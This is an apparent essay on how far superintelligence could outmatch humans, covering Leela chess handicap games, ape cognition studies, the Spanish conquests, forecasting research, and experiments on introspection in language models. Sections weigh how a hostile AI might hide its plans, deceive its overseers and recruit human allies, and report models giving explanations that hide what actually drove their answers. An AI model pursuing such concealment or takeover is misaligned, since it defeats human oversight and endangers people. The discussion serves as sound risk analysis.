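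In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. Even then, of the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14. He had lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that earlier practice against Leela without its queen had helped. Leela often kept the position closed, and people took more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

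### Skill, time and material

Leela plays much better without a queen than Stockfish did, and strength at ordinary chess can't explain the difference, because both engines are far stronger than any human at it. If Leela plays at about 2400 in blitz without a queen, it is some 1,700 points above the level that titotal's result implies for Stockfish. Part of that gap comes from playing faster games. Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a drop of about 600 points. That figure is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different, but it is close to the usual estimate for ordinary chess, which Leela Chess Zero gives as around 500.

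Subtracting 600 points for slow play would put Leela without its queen at about 1800, still well above Stockfish. A grandmaster rated 2500 could expect to score about 98 percent against a player at that level, but only 64 percent against one rated 2400. The forum post's conclusion is therefore probably right for slow games and wrong for blitz. The result of titotal's experiment was correct for Stockfish but a poor guide to what the best possible player could do without a queen.

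It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from exploiting human weaknesses. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. An engine can learn this without any information about people. Joshi's comparison is better evidence that the model of the opponent matters, because it changed only how the engine searched. With the wrong model, searching more led to worse results.

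An engine can't win from a truly lost position unless its opponent makes a mistake. Nobody has proved that an extra queen always wins against perfect play, but no serious player doubts it. The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on how often people make mistakes, which they do much more often when they have to hurry. For this reason, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) complained in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz results prove nothing. That is too strong, because many real decisions also have to be made quickly, but the effect of time pressure is a good reason to distrust any single figure for what superior play is worth.

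Some handicaps are still too large for Leela. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects games played at handicaps of up to a queen and both rooks. In the comments, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games describes beating Leela when it started without bishops or knights. They won after several attempts, by exchanging a few more pieces until Leela had so few moves left that they could check each one for danger. The data probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge. On the other hand, Leela learned from a model of people in general, and a future version could study its opponent's past games.

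### Brains against resources

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles argued that there is no point in working out the details, since you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similar advantage in resources. They might also win with help from a less intelligent AI that was easier to control.

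Leela's results weaken this reply but don't refute it. The reasoning that an amateur can win with an extra queen would also have led many strong players to bet on themselves against Leela and lose. But titotal's more general claim, that for any level of intelligence there is some disadvantage it can't overcome, is true in chess and very likely true elsewhere. The practical question is how large the disadvantage has to be, which we can't learn from chess.

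Real conflicts differ from chess in several ways that favor the more intelligent side. Chess players can see the whole board, but in a real conflict an AI could hide its plans and resources. It could also invent new weapons or tools and persuade some people to change sides, neither of which is possible in chess. A mind that thinks thousands of times faster might also get extra moves, whereas chess players take turns. titotal accepts most of these points and adds that outnumbered human generals have often won.

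The material gap could also be much larger than a queen. An AI that people caught early might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on people for its electricity and computers. titotal writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". One commenter answered that an intelligent AI would not reveal itself while it was so weak, and that noticing its deception would also be a contest of intelligence. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the AI can judge correctly when it is strong enough to win, and that it makes no revealing mistakes before then.

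Practice matters too. Leela's networks had hundreds of thousands of training games against imitations of human players, and Xiong could lose on the first day and play again later. A real conflict might give neither side a chance to practice. An AI could learn a lot about people from their writing, but it would be harder to learn how governments and armies would respond to something that had never happened before.

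Stockfish has blind spots that people might hope to exploit, but it still beats everyone because the positions that expose them are rare and hard to reach against it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way through a locked position. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, yet Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until a rule that ends such games is about to apply. An amateur who commented on Kaufman's post tried to lock the position in blitz games against Leela, which played without a rook. He drew 5 of 14 games this way and lost the other 9.

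## How far do comparisons with animals and conquerors carry?

Chess shows what superior skill can do when both sides must follow the same rules. Writers who expect much more from a superintelligence usually compare humans with chimpanzees. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" gave our ancestors a great leap in cognitive ability. The book's abstract notes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas. If a modest change to a primate brain had these effects, another design change might put a new mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

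This argument assumes that humans dominate because each person is more intelligent than each chimpanzee, and that a similar step up in intelligence can happen again. Both assumptions are disputable, but the comparison can still be used to test other arguments without relying on them. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued that the most intelligent people don't have exceptional power over the world, so a more intelligent machine wouldn't either. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, Yudkowsky answered that the most intelligent chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon. The range of ability within one species therefore doesn't show what other kinds of mind can do.

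### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, a young child should do better than an ape at most kinds of mental task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each child and ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a puzzle after watching someone else do it.

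| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks overall, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and that these skills make the rest of human thinking possible.

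The averages make the results look more clear-cut than they are. The social score is the average of three groups of tasks, one of which consists entirely of copying a demonstrated solution, with only three tries per participant. Without that group, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four physical tasks that involved cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to a difference in general intelligence.

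The children were also only two years old, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. The children had far more mental growth ahead of them, so equal scores show only that people start out at a similar level. Herrmann and colleagues attribute most of the later growth to culture, but their test can't separate the effect of culture from that of brain growth.

Other animals' scores are another reason for caution. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and their results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either chimpanzees are no more intelligent than monkeys and ravens, or the tests miss some of what makes chimpanzees more intelligent. If the tests miss some of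 that, they could also miss part of the difference between chimpanzees and us.

### What people learn from one another

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is intelligent enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People survive because each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds a little to it.

One of their examples is the British explorer Sir John Franklin, whose ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. His expedition was the best equipped in British polar history, but everyone died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbor means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters there. He learned from the Netsilik how to make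 skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is unequal, because Franklin had about 130 men to feed and Amundsen had a crew of six.

The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better example. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older members of the group, who knew the most. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but didn't know how to make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, and their numbers fell, until other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and reintroduced them. The Polar Inuit needed the tools badly and had the same brains as the people who made them, but couldn't reinvent them.

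The timing of human progress also points to culture. Our species is about 200,000 years old, but people started farming only about 12,000 years ago. In a passage quoted under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He exaggerates, since people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and no ape has done anything similar. But he is probably right that the Industrial Revolution didn't come from better brains. According to Bostrom, the economy of 5000 BC took two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level, and today's economy grows that much every ninety minutes. Almost all of that acceleration happened without any important change to the brain, so we can't infer from the speed of human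 progress how quickly a better brain would produce results.

One reply is that only some brains can acquire a culture like ours. The apes in the 2007 study had grown up in close contact with people, yet they learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. Boyd and colleagues themselves think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds.

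Chollet pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, but this doesn't mean the ability to see comes entirely from outside. Nearly all children grow up among people, so natural selection didn't favor children who could manage without them.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. A fairly small change in individual brains could have had enormous effects because it allowed knowledge to build up. Whether another change could do the same is less clear. One commenter on the forum post argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, so an AI could only do faster what we already do. But Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that animal cultures accumulate changes too,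 and that human culture differs because it is open-ended. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. If Morgan and Feldman are right, the commenter's division between species that accumulate knowledge and species that don't is too simple.

AI could also accumulate knowledge much faster than we do because, as Bostrom noted on the website Edge, each new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. Current AI systems learned most of what they know from human writing, so they start with much of our culture but don't necessarily go beyond it. MIRI's example of an AI that did go beyond it is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. It could do this because a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly. To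 surpass our knowledge of medicine, an AI would have to test at least some of its ideas on living things.

### Is there a ladder of species?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that species don't stand on a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has evolved for the same three billion years, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability. Kelly thinks that AI will differ from us in many ways, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

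Kelly is right that animals can't all be ranked on a single scale, and neither can AI systems and people. But species can evolve for equally long without becoming equally capable, as bacteria and people have. The comparison with chimpanzees requires only that people can do many things other animals can't, and that these abilities give people control over what happens to other animals, not that all species can be ranked. For example, people decide whether to fish for octopuses, even though octopuses may be better than people at living as octopuses do.

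*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the more serious objection that humans are the only example of a more intelligent animal controlling less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but they don't rule over leopards, which sometimes kill them. The post suggests that humans crossed some threshold that no other animal has reached, and that there may or may not be another above us.

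The lack of other examples is also a reason not to treat such a step as inevitable. The chimpanzee line has had the same six million years as ours since the two separated, and it hasn't taken that step.

A commenter adds that intelligence doesn't always help in a conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window will beat a more intelligent opponent who doesn't want to die.

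### Universal explainers and closed minds

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the field of quantum computing, thinks there is no higher threshold. He argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that the human brain can run any program that doesn't need too much time or memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. And if another mind had a circuit that gave it some insight we lacked, we could build a device that produced the same signals and connect it to our brains. Deutsch therefore thinks people can understand any explanation that another mind can, and he rejects the idea that an AI could be to us as we are to ants.

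Deutsch also guesses that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by rearranging its brain, neuron by neuron, and that an ape probably has enough memory for this. If he is right, chimpanzees face no absolute barrier to understanding quantum mechanics, yet none has ever understood it. People could likewise be able in principle to understand everything a superintelligence thinks, and still fall hopelessly behind.

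Patel raised a similar difficulty about people. In a survey of American adults, more than a fifth couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that they could learn quantum computing if they wanted it enough and first learned the culture that goes with it. Patel thought a simpler explanation was that people differ in ability. Whoever is right, many people will never learn quantum computing, and whether they could have makes little practical difference.

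The main thing Deutsch's argument leaves out is time. Working out Deep Blue's moves by hand is possible in principle but too slow to be useful. At one step per second, a person would need about a million years to do what a computer does in nine hours at a billion steps per second. Kelly, who is otherwise skeptical about superintelligence, also says that all thinking is equivalent only if we ignore time. A reply in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* likewise argues that limits of quantity amount to limits of quality here.

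Deutsch could answer that the person should use the computer. But if the computer does the thinking and the person reads the result, the person has the answer but not the ability to find it, like an amateur who copies a chess program's moves. If the person and the computer are connected much more closely than that, the person has become a new kind of mind, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already includes people with sufficiently altered brains. Deutsch's view is therefore compatible with superintelligence, and rules out only thoughts that people could never have, whatever they added to their brains.

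In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some things are beyond the understanding of brains like ours. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't understand electrons. McGinn thinks people likewise can't understand how the brain produces consciousness, though he thinks the explanation itself involves nothing miraculous. We experience consciousness directly, but introspection never shows us how it depends on the brain. We can still recognize the problem because that takes less understanding than solving it.

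McGinn admits that a long history of failure is only suggestive. He also mentions John Locke, who thought in the 17th century that the true science of matter would always be beyond us and seems to have been wrong. So far, people have also understood at least part of the new mathematics that AI has produced. But this record is biased in Deutsch's favor, because we can find out that a theory was within our reach by understanding it, while no observation could prove that a theory was permanently beyond us.

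The two views conflict less than they seem to, because McGinn's claim is about minds as they are now, while Deutsch's includes any equipment we might add. A monkey with a sufficiently rebuilt brain could understand electrons, even if no existing monkey can.

### Are we barely intelligent enough?

Another argument does not depend on universality. Evolution made our ancestors more intelligent gradually, and they built a civilization more or less as soon as they could. Much more intelligent descendants haven't had time to evolve since then, so we should expect to be close to the lowest level of intelligence that can build a civilization.

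The weak point is "as soon as they could". People lived for perhaps 190,000 years before they began farming, so they may have been intelligent enough for a long time but lacked a suitable climate, a large enough population or luck. We could then be somewhat above the minimum intelligence needed to build cities. But that doesn't imply we are near the maximum, as Kelly suggests we might be. It would be a strange coincidence if the least intelligence needed to build cities were also about the most any mind could have.

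Yudkowsky also points out that our ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years. Large brains use a lot of energy, so he infers that each addition must have brought increasing benefits. This is some evidence against diminishing returns, but only for survival and reproduction over the range our ancestors covered. If Boyd and colleagues are right, much of the benefit may have come from learning better from others. Nobody can infer from this how much a further increase would help with physics or politics, or how large the next gap would be.

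### The conquistadors

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that groups of people have repeatedly used small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. The conquistadors and the people they conquered had essentially the same brains, so if small advantages were enough for them to dominate, the larger ones that AI could have should be more than enough.

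Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. His men had steel swords, guns and horses, none of which the Aztecs had. Yet in 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed hundreds of them. By the final siege, Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, but a civil war had just divided the empire.

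Dividing the credit for these victories into percentages for technology, disease, allies and planning makes little sense, because each depended on the others. The Spanish would have been less attractive allies without their weapons and horses, and far too few to besiege Tenochtitlan without allies. Planning mattered, since Cortés found out who resented the Aztecs and used that resentment. But nobody planned the smallpox epidemic, and the Spanish didn't know what caused the disease.

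We also remember successful conquerors more than failed ones. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons as the conquerors who succeeded, but only four of his men reached Mexico.

The Spanish victories are good evidence that a small group can sometimes defeat a much larger one, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence because both sides had the same kind of brain. The Spanish also arrived with technology that millions of people had developed over centuries. An AI would start inside our civilization, with tools its opponents also had, and would have to invent or steal any advantage beyond the quality and speed of its thinking.

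A far more intelligent AI might find allies more easily than weapons. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help Cortés against the Aztecs, and they ended up under Spanish rule too. People who helped an AI against their rivals could make a similar mistake.

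## How much would fewer biases and better introspection help?

A mind could also do better than us simply by making fewer mistakes. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgment that causes errors in a predictable direction, whereas random error, or noise, can go in any direction. A remedy for one often doesn't reduce the other.

### Bias and noise

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 3 kilograms too heavy on average, and its readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. Statisticians often measure accuracy by squaring each error and taking the average, which gives a simple formula:

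Mean squared error = bias² + variance

The scale's total error is 3² + 4² = 25. Correcting the bias would reduce it to 16, and removing the scatter instead would reduce it to 9. Averaging 16 independent readings would cut the variance from 16 to 1 and the total error to 10, but more readings could never get it below 9. Similarly, averaging the answers of many copies of an AI could remove much of their noise but none of the biases they share.

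Forecasts can also go wrong for lack of information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, give the example of a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks forecasters for the probability of two heads. We can score each forecaster by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else:

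| Forecaster | Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | 0% after tails, 60% after heads | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

In this example the bias adds little error, but the noise adds so much that the last forecaster would do better to ignore the toss and always say 25 percent. Even the best forecaster in the table still has some error, because nobody can see the second toss in advance.

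### Does intelligence remove bias?

Intelligent people are often no less biased than others. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) report seven studies in which many well-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it; the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it; and myside bias, in which people treat evidence and arguments in a way that favors their own opinions. Stanovich (2013) reports that across many kinds of experiment, the size of myside bias has very little relation to intelligence.

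Intelligence does help with some other biases. Suppose a light turns red 70 percent of the time and green 30 percent, at random, and you have to guess the color each time. If you always guess red, you are right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70 percent of the turns, and are right only about 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). More intelligent people are less likely to do this. They are also less likely to accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion.

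A plausible explanation is that intelligence helps people work out an answer once they notice there is something to work out. People guessing the color of the light know they face a problem. In a typical framing experiment, some people read that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients and others read that 400 will die. Someone who reads only one version has no reason to suspect that the other would have changed their mind. This fits the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which describes framing and several other classic biases as quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

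Most of these studies used university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, and this narrower range makes correlations look weaker. Some tests of bias are also closely related to intelligence. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer, and scores on it correlate at about 0.44 with scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

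People are also bad at noticing their own biases. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travelers at an airport. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had a slightly larger blind spot. People who claimed to be less biased than others generally did no better on tests of bias.

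A *New Yorker* article took this to mean that intelligent people are more biased. The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the study found most biases to be somewhat weaker in more able people, and only the blind spot to be larger.

Raising a mind's IQ and reducing its biases are therefore partly separate improvements. A mind made much better at solving problems might still have its biases, even if it reported that they were gone. However, these correlations come from differences among people, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

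### What superforecasters gained from better judgment

Some of the best evidence on the value of good judgment comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of hundreds of events, such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. At the end of each year, the researchers named the top 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work in teams.

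The tournament used the Brier score, which is the average squared error from the coin example. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports scores on a scale with numbers twice as large, so they are halved here. In the first year, the superforecasters scored about 0.125 and everyone else about 0.185. Part of that gap was probably luck, because the researchers chose the superforecasters for their good results. But luck wouldn't have lasted into the second year, when the superforecasters improved to 0.035. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other forecasters did 100 days ahead.

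Satopää and colleagues compared superforecasters with untrained people who worked alone, using their forecasts on 140 questions 30 days before the answer was known. The untrained people scored 0.19 and the superforecasters 0.08, where lower is better. A person who always says they are 75 percent sure, and is right 75 percent of the time, would score about 0.19. To score 0.08, they would have to be about 91 percent sure and right that often.

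The untrained forecasters did worse than this suggests. The questions were about whether something would change, and it did in only about a fifth of cases. Someone who answered "20 percent" to every question without reading them would have scored about 0.16.

Satopää and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the superforecasters' advantage among bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to rate change as too likely or too unlikely overall. Information is the part of the variation in people's forecasts that follows what actually happens, and noise is the rest. Less noise accounted for half of the advantage, less bias for about a third, and better information for the remainder. This suggests that making less noisy forecasts mattered more than noticing subtle clues in the news, which earlier accounts had emphasized.

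The biases psychologists study may still be important despite this result, because the model counts overconfidence as noise, along with any bias that pushes forecasts up on some questions and down on others. This may help explain why a tutorial that warned people against overconfidence and other biases improved their score from 0.21 to 0.19 almost entirely by reducing noise.

The model also estimates where the improvement would come from if forecasters became perfect. For untrained people, about 55 percent would come from removing all the noise, 25 percent from removing bias and 20 percent from perfect information. For people in trained teams, who were already better, only 17 percent would come from removing bias and 27 percent from perfect information. As judgment improves, a larger share of the remaining error comes from missing information, which a mind can't always obtain by thinking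 harder.

Averaging many people's forecasts is an easier way to reduce noise than finding exceptional people. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and make better use of information.

Superforecasters had a bias of their own in the last ten days before a question closed, when they often gave probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying too hard to win. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent will score slightly better 19 times out of 20 and much worse the other time. This slightly worsens their average score but makes them more likely to come first. A more intelligent mind with the same incentive might do the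 same more skillfully.

Forecasters in the tournament also received regular scores, which people in many jobs never do. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and parole officers and stockbrokers among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and soon learn whether they were right. A superintelligence could learn more from each result than we do, but it would still need results.

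### Biases that save effort

Some biases may be sensible for a mind with limited time. Suppose you are estimating a quantity and your first guess is 80 too low. Each second of thought halves the error, to 40, then 20, 10 and 5. If a second of your time is worth 8 units of accuracy, you should stop after three seconds, because the fourth would gain only 5. Your answer will be 10 too low, or 10 too high if your first guess was 80 too high. Psychologists would call this anchoring, but the accuracy you would gain by thinking longer isn't worth the time.

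If each step took a thousandth of the time, it would be worth taking 13 steps, and the error would shrink to about 0.01. A faster mind would therefore be much less biased on the same problem. But it would probably take on problems that were too hard for us, and would have to stop early on some of those.

Biases can also make up for a lack of data. Suppose another scale has no bias, but its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, so a single reading has a mean squared error of 25. Your guess by eye is 4 kilograms too low. The average of the reading and your guess will be 2 kilograms too low on average, but its scatter will be only 2.5 kilograms. Its mean squared error is then 2² + 2.5² = 10.25, less than half that of the reading alone. If you had 100 readings, their average would have a mean squared error of 0.25, and averaging that with your guess would raise the error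 to about 4.

A habit that works well with little data can do harm when data is plentiful. No finite mind has unlimited data about everything, so even a superintelligence would need some assumptions that bias its conclusions. It might choose them better than we do and drop them sooner once it had enough data.

This defense doesn't cover every bias. A book by Stanovich examines arguments that these experiments don't show irrationality, including the argument that the tasks demand more computation than people can manage. If a bias came only from limited mental capacity, people with more capacity should show less of it. Many biases correlate only weakly with intelligence, which counts against this explanation, although IQ tests may not measure the capacity that matters. Some biases also don't seem to save any effort, such as finishing a bad meal because it was expensive.

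### How well people know their own reasons

A mind could correct its mistakes more easily if it knew why it made them. Introspection is a mind's access to its own states and to the real causes of its judgments, and people are often much worse at it than they think.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible reason.

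In 2005, Swedish researchers led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at most about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that were only in the photograph they had rejected.

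These were quick choices with little at stake, and people would presumably notice if someone swapped something that mattered more to them. The photograph experiment shows that someone can give a sincere and fluent explanation that can't be true, but it doesn't show that people were unaware of their reasons when they first chose.

### What real access would allow

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps and a mistake in one of them makes every later result wrong. Checking only the final answer can show you that there is a mistake, but not where it is. If you can also see the intermediate results, you can check the middle one to find out which half contains the mistake, then check the middle of that half, and so on. Ten checks are enough to find the faulty step, and you can then fix it without redoing the steps before it. This works only if you can tell whether an intermediate result is right,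 which is much harder for a judgment about a person's character than for a sum.

Introspection would be especially useful against bias. Someone who knows that their scale reads 3 kilograms too heavy can subtract 3, but if the readings are noisy, they can only trust each one less. In the model that Satopää and colleagues used, an untrained forecaster who knew the size of their own bias and noise, and corrected for both, would do as well as a noise-free forecaster with about a quarter of their information. Much of the information would still be lost, because you can know how noisy your judgment is without knowing which parts are noise. To find those parts, you would have to see what went into each judgment.

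### Can AI systems detect planted concepts?

AI systems learn from human writing and make some of the same mistakes as people. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Like the shoppers, they were influenced by an answer's position but gave other reasons for choosing it. Those models are out of date, but a fluent explanation from a newer one could be wrong in the same way. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't rely on the explanation alone.

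One way to test a language model's introspection is to plant a thought and ask the model whether it notices. A language model represents ideas as patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, asked a model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for the idea of bread. Finally, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

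At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injected thoughts, the model showed signs of awareness in just 2 of 50 answers.

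Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the photograph swap. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had said it. This suggests that the model checked its earlier internal state, which people in the photograph experiment apparently failed to do. But anyone who can alter that state can also make the model claim that it chose something it didn't.

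Later work found the same ability in models that anyone can download, but showed that it is mostly an ability to notice that something is wrong. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large models on 821 concepts. At the best settings, one detected 54 percent of injections and the other 32 percent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time. Three-quarters of the first model's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something unusual has happened and then make up an account of what it was.

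Their controls also show how easily an injection can produce false reports. At one setting, the first model said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these false claims, so a general tendency to say yes may explain part of the result but can't explain all of it.

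*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how one model detects a thought. Some parts of the network respond to many kinds of unusual activity and suppress later parts that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Largely separate parts name the concept. Before the later stages of training, the model lacked this ability and claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. A small trained addition to the finished model raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points, even for concepts that weren't in the addition's training, so current models could probably become much better at this.

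A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a model that almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false claims rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers then carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, so the model had some information about the content, but not much. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injected concept becomes more likely to appear in a model's answers whether or not the model has recognized it.

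*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the strongest criticism. In the original test, something unusual happens only when a thought has been injected, so a model can pass by detecting only that something is unusual. The paper added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, but its activations were left unchanged. Two models that had passed the original test often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. They couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

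Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to make this distinction, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large, and would often be right without understanding its own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models detect interventions far more reliably than they identify them, and that an injection can make a model more likely to say yes.

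A general signal that something is wrong would still be useful, because it could prompt a mind to check its work. But finding the faulty step in a long chain of reasoning requires knowing what went wrong and where, and both people and current models are bad at identifying that.

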